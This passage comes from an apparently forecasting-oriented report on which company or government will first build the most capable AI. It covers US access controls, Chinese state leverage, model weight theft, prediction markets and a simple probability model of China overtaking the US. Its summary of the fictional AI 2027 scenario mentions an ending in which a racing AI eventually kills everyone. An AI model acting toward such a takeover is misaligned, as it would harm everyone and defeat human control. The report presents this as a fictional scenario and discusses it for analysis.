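The legal basis was weak. Downloading a model's weights probably counts as an export, but a customer who types a question receives only an answer. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could point to distillation, in which a customer extracts some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. Anthropic's own warnings about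 Chinese companies would support this argument. According to the essay, however, it is unlikely to succeed because existing rules do not treat the mere possibility of reverse engineering as a release of technology.

The order worked despite its weak legal basis. According to S&P Global (2026), the department issued it without a review by other agencies, and a senior official told Congress that none was required. For 18 days, the government controlled who could use the most capable model in the world, although Anthropic had built the model and still held it.

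### The government's private arrangements

Most of the government's measures in 2026 were officially voluntary for companies. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a system in which companies could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

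The next month, CNBC reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The report relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

The details of the framework, which the White House finished in August, are hard to check. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A source told Axios that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". These descriptions could both be right, because no published rule obliges a company to cooperate, but every company saw in June how quickly the government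 could take a model off the market.

Early access lets the government use a model sooner but doesn't give it control of the weights. An agency with the full 30 days would be about a month ahead of the public, and the frontier usually gains a little over one ECI point in that time. If companies also hold back their releases for those 30 days, the models on sale will understate the American lead by up to a month more.

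Outsiders may also find it harder to measure that lead. British evaluators have produced some of the best public comparisons of American and Chinese models, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give them new models until it was satisfied that American systems were secure, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to the White House, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

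### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how such a project might work. The government could nationalise the leading developers or contract with them as private companies.

Either version would need secure data centres, but they found that American data centres rely on Chinese-made parts that could hide tools for spying or sabotage. Replacing those suppliers would take years. They want the government to start work on secure sites immediately, whether or not it launches a full project, because it could not add the security later.

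There was still no such project in December 2026. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission trains scientific models, and the arrangements of 2026 gave the government influence over the companies but not ownership. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the scenario's team does not predict full nationalisation but thinks AI companies will end up in the same category as uranium miners.

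A US government takeover of AI companies would not by itself move the lead to another country. It might lengthen the American lead if the government combined several companies' chips and researchers, or shorten it if the best researchers resigned. If the government merged the companies before the most capable model was trained, the national project would be its builder, but seizing a finished model would not change who built it.

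### How Beijing directs its companies

China's government has more ways to direct its developers and faces less resistance from the courts. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. Developers must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. State-backed investors also own small stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, sometimes with a seat on the board. Anthropic won one of its two cases against the US government, but a Chinese company would have little hope of winning a similar case in China.

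Beijing could therefore take control of any Chinese model quickly and quietly. That would do little to help it build the most capable AI first, because the best Chinese model is still months behind. The power would be more useful after a theft, when the state could give the stolen weights to whichever company had the chips to improve them.

American intelligence agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies in the same way. Harris and Harris argued in 2025 that China might at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government did. Companies agreed in 2026 to give the government early access, which should have reduced that risk.

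### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that combines several of these routes. Its authors meant it as a concrete guess that others could check. In it, the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario in which the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. It gathers the best researchers around DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, and sends more than 80% of the country's new chips to one site beside a nuclear power station. DeepCent is still about six months behind OpenBrain, the leading American company. In January 2027 OpenBrain has an unreleased model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research on better training methods. China steals the model's weights a month later.

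The theft of Agent-2 gives China a limited advantage because the model is the best in the world for only about a month. China has to get it running well on fewer chips, while OpenBrain uses thousands of copies to develop its successor, Agent-3, by March. The theft's political effect lasts longer, because the American government becomes more involved and fear of losing to China makes a slowdown harder to accept.

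The scenario has two endings, and governments shape both. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, the United States deploys its AI throughout the armed forces, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers to make the AI safe. It then has a large enough compute lead to strike a deal with China's AI.

AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. By the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

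The same review found the six-month Chinese lag "basically right", since the gap was then measured at about four months, which was probably an underestimate. The prediction about the Chinese state has been less accurate. The review found no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects or made acquiring compute a priority, though its writers say they are not China experts.

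## How to turn the evidence into probabilities

Estimating each actor's chance of being first from measurements of lag, chips and money takes judgement. Stating the estimate as a percentage, such as 10%, lets readers check it later, whereas "unlikely" is too vague to check.

### The procedure

The assessor starts by writing a question that two people who disagree could eventually settle, such as "Which actor will have trained the most capable general-purpose model in existence on 31 December 2028?" The words "in existence" mean that unreleased and secret models count. A question about models on sale would be easier to settle, but it would exclude secret programmes.

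The list of actors has to cover every possibility without overlap. Each developer therefore appears once, and a government gets credit only for a model it trains itself or through a national project. The last row covers everyone else, such as the French company Mistral.

The assessor gives each actor a starting probability based on its present position and resources, then adjusts it for what secrecy could hide and for the chance that the lead changes hands. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so anyone who wants to double China's has to say whose should fall. Finally, the assessor writes down in advance which events would change the estimate, because surprises are easy to explain away after they happen.

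### A model of overtaking

The hardest probability to estimate is that of a Chinese developer overtaking the American ones. In a simple model, China's lag grows or shrinks at random each month. These changes partly cancel out, so the typical total change grows with the square root of time. If the lag typically changes by 4 months over one year, it typically changes by 4 × √2, or about 5.7 months, over two years.

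China is ahead at the end if the drift has more than wiped out the lag:

P = Φ(−L ÷ (s × √T))

L is the present lag in months and T is the number of years. s is the standard deviation of the lag's drift over one year, so about two times in three the lag ends a year within s months of where it started. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

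With a lag of 6 months, T = 2 and s = 4, the formula gives 6 / 5.7 = 1.06. About 14% of a bell curve lies more than 1.06 standard deviations below the middle, so China has about a 14% chance of being ahead after two years.

| Present lag | Ahead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 23% | 30% | 35% |
| 6 months | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 months | 1% | 6% | 13% |

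The drift of 4 months is a judgement. Recent events roughly fit it, but they cover only one five-month period, which is too little to test it. China was about five months behind after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and six to nine months behind in early December. Taking the middle of that range, the gap grew by 2.5 months, close to the model's typical five-month change of 2.6 months.

The formula gives the chance that China is ahead on one particular day. The chance that it leads at some point during the two years is twice as high, or 29% for a lag of 6 months. This is because once China has drawn level, random drift is equally likely to put it ahead or behind, so it ends up ahead in only half of the cases where it catches up.

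The model's assumptions are weak. It assumes the lag has no trend, although China's shortage of chips could make the lag grow steadily. It also leaves out compounding, in which the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, so it may overstate China's chance. And it assumes no sudden shock, such as a long American pause, which could make China's chance much higher than the formula's estimate.

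The model also treats catching up and overtaking as equally hard. Distillation and published methods can bring a follower close to the leader but give little help in passing it. Epoch AI's measured lag has not fallen below four months since 2023, which may be a sign of this. If something does hold the follower back as it gets close, the model's 14% is too high.

### A worked table

China is seven to ten months behind when unreleased models are included. The middle of that range, 8.5 months, gives a 7% chance that China will be ahead at the end of 2028.

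If the lag has a trend, the assessor replaces L with the lag expected at the end of the period. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the lag tends to grow by two months a year, a 40% chance of no trend and a 20% chance that it tends to shrink by two months a year. The expected lags after two years are 12.5, 8.5 and 4.5 months, which give China chances of 1%, 7% and 21%. The average, weighted by the probability of each trend, is 7.5%.

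Then suppose a 5% chance of a shock that brings the two sides level, after which China would have an even chance of winning:

0.95 × 7.5% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 10%

The shock could be a long American pause or a theft of model weights followed by sabotage. A theft counts only if it helps China train a better model of its own.

China's 10% probability includes one percentage point for a state programme. This assumes a 10% chance that Beijing pools the country's chips in time and, if it does, a 10% chance that the project builds the most capable AI first.

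The table uses an assumed 5% chance that the US government merges the leading developers early enough to matter, and a 60% chance that the merged project then trains the best model. Multiplying these gives 3%. The possibility of a secret programme adds about 1%, which is a starting probability of 2% lowered slightly because there is no trace of one.

| Actor | Main inputs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
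| US companies | What remains | 85% |
| Chinese companies | Lag, trend and shock, less the state's share | 9% |
| US government programme | National project 3%, secret programme 1% | 4% |
| Chinese state programme | 10% chance of pooling, 10% chance of then winning | 1% |
| Israel's defence establishment | 1% chance of a large enough cluster, 5% chance of then winning | Under 0.1% |
| Others | Judgement | 1% |

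The figures are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably give China 5% or 20%. A figure of 20% for Israel would be much harder to defend, because Israel would need a cluster dozens of times larger than all the known AI processors in the country.

Dividing the 85% among companies is largely guesswork. The lead has changed so often that being ahead today is only a small advantage over two years. A sensible starting point is to share 80 percentage points equally among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and leave five for xAI, Meta and newcomers.

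### Which input matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the simple model. The baseline is a lag of 8.5 months and a 7% chance for China at the end of 2028.

| Input | Range | Chance that China is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Lag grows by 2 months a year, or shrinks by 2 | 1% to 21% |
| Date | End of 2027, or end of 2031 | 2% to 17% |
| Random drift | 3 months a year, or 6 | 2% to 16% |
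| Levelling shock | 0% chance, or 15% | 7% to 13% |
| Present lag | 10 months, or 7 | 4% to 11% |

The trend matters most because it adds up year after year, while random movements partly cancel. Estimating how many chips China will have in 2028 is therefore more useful than measuring its current lag to the nearest month.

The US government's chance of being first depends mainly on politics. If the chance of a timely national project were 20% instead of 5%, the government's chance of being first would rise from 4% to 13%. Nearly all of that increase would be taken from the US companies' share, so the chance that the US is the first country would barely change.

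### Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

On a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 9 cents implies a probability of about 9%. Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* traded at that price in May 2026. Later trades were mostly at 6 to 8 cents, according to Struct's page of the same name, which tracks the market.

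The contract's price is close to the 9% for Chinese companies in the worked table, but the two figures measure different things. The contract pays if a Chinese company "owns the model that has the highest arena score" at any moment before the end of 2026. That is a much shorter period than in the worked example, but holding first place briefly is enough. Arena also ranks models by people's votes.

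Few people set these prices. Struct counted 195 traders and $25,000 of trading on the Chinese question. In May, ByteDance alone stood at 15% in Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, while the price for all Chinese companies together was 9% in the other market. Small differences in the rules might explain part of that gap. Alibaba stood at 9% although nobody had traded its contract. Prices in such thin markets are little better than one person's guess.

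Forecasts about individual companies changed quickly in 2026. In the middle of the year, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* put Anthropic's chances at 67%, Google's at 15% and OpenAI's at 11%. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reported that by 13 October traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of that month and OpenAI less than 1%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index throughout October. If the October question used Arena, as Polymarket's other questions of this kind do, traders were probably right to dismiss OpenAI, because they were predicting Arena votes rather than capability. Arena also does business with the companies it ranks, and its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

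The rules of a prediction market can decide which company wins. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* gives the rules of a Polymarket question for 2025. That question used Arena scores with "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting that sway voters. The question about Chinese companies uses scores without this adjustment. Under the 2025 rules, a tie went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet.

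A market on the Kalshi exchange shows how traders can lean too heavily on the current leader. Traders bet on whose model will top the coding average of the LiveBench benchmark on 31 December 2026. In August, Claude Fable 5 led by two points and traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, mainly because OpenAI had not yet released a coding version of its newest model. The panel also gave 9.5% to companies without a contract in the market. One of these, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place with an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so an assessor would have to decide which of the two companies had built it.

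On Metaculus, a forecasting platform without betting, the question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) is tied to AGI rather than to a date. When 61 people had answered, the forecast was 34.6% for Alphabet, 21.2% for OpenAI and 18.2% for Anthropic, which left 26% for everyone else. The worked table gives American companies a higher probability, partly because it covers only the next two years. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. With four years to catch up, China's chance in the simple model rises from 7% to 14%.

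The extra time also helps governments. An undated forecast on the Metaculus question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* puts the chance that the group belongs to "a nationalized organization" in any country at 12%. The worked table gives the American and Chinese state programmes a combined 5%. None of these forecasts gives a separate figure for Israel's defence establishment.

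China can look much stronger when the question is about something other than who builds the most capable AI first. The play-money market *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, on which only 24 people had traded, gives the United States 38% and China 22%. It is about where AI will first bring economic growth of more than 30% a year, which depends on factories and adoption as well as on models.

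### How past forecasts fared

Most scored AI forecasts concern how fast AI would improve, not who would lead, and they have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that *superforecasters* (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

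Todd's clearest example is mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd also expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

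Other reviews are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
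| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that to about 75% in July. Prominent public predictions have fared worse. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of the five that had come due by August 2026 was right, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. However, the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its count is weak evidence about how accurate careful forecasters are.

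Expertise has helped forecasters less than one might expect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict risks from AI, pandemics and other causes. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025 and finds that the specialists were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

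This record affects the estimate of who will be first. If forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress and AGI arrives in two years instead of four, China has less time to catch up, and its chance of being first in the simple model falls from 14% to 7%.

Forecasts of who will lead have a short record, but it shows how easily favourites change. When Kalshi opened a market in November 2024 on which company would have the best model at the end of 2025, traders expected OpenAI to win, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. For two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, xAI was the favourite at 35%. Google finished the year in first place on Arena.

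AI systems can now make forecasts of this kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports this. But Alexander notes that their skill at conditional questions still needs testing, and an assessor needs answers to such questions, for example how China's chance would change if it could import Nvidia chips freely. Some of the strongest models are made by companies in the ranking, so it would be better to use forecasts from several developers' models.

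### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count a company twice, once on its own and once as part of its country. If a list gives "China" 10%, DeepSeek 4% and Alibaba 3%, either the two companies' chances are counted twice or "China" means only the state and the list doesn't say so. A list that includes both OpenAI and "the US military with OpenAI's model" has the same problem.

Secrecy widens the range of what an actor might have, but it does not supply chips. Not knowing how advanced a secret programme is, therefore, is not a reason to give it the same chance as a known leader.

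Announcements are also a poor guide. Under the rules of the forecasting question *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?*, the first credible announcement counts even if scientists later dispute it, which favours whoever is most willing to claim AGI.

The reaction to Kimi K3 shows how people treat one release as a trend. The day after Moonshot announced it, International Business Times' *China Just Unveiled An AI Model That Rivals America's Best* (2026) said in its headline that Silicon Valley was no longer clearly leading. In October, Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that it lost that place within about a week, when Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index. By December, China was further behind than in July.

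A stricter test would have avoided this mistake. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese developer will reach first place on a major leaderboard. It counts only a broad ranking, and the result must survive routine updates. An assessor could usefully apply the same rule to smaller changes, waiting for the next American release and at least two independent evaluations before moving China's figure by more than a few points.

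### Signs that should change the estimate

The table lists events that would justify a large change in the probabilities before the end of 2028. The new figures follow from the inputs above, so they are no more certain than those inputs.

| Sign | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| A Chinese model comes within three months of the best American one and stays there after the next American release | China rises to 20% or more |
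| China is more than a year behind at the end of 2027 | China falls to about 3% |
| Chinese developers import Nvidia chips by the million | China rises to about 20% |
| Every leading American developer pauses for nine months or more and China's do not | China rises to about 50% |
| Beijing takes chips from companies such as Alibaba for a single project | The Chinese state rises to about 10%, mostly at the companies' expense |
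| Washington merges the leading developers | The US government rises to about 60%, mostly at the companies' expense |
| One American company leads by a growing margin for more than 216 days | That company takes most of the 85%, and China falls |
| A site with a million chips has no identifiable user, or dozens of training specialists leave for unknown jobs | The government most likely to be responsible rises by several points |
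| One Israeli military customer reserves a million chips for a single model | Israel rises to about 5% |

A pause in AI training is the sign to watch most closely at the end of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports the odds that traders gave on 10 October for a pause that month. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that the delay Anthropic announced in late November came with a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement.

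Anthropic's delay of about six weeks is too short to change the table much. If every leading American developer lost six weeks and the Chinese ones lost none, China's lag would fall from 8.5 months to about seven, and its chance in the simple model would rise from 7% to 11%. With only Anthropic delayed, OpenAI and Google can keep advancing the American frontier, so China's chance should barely change.
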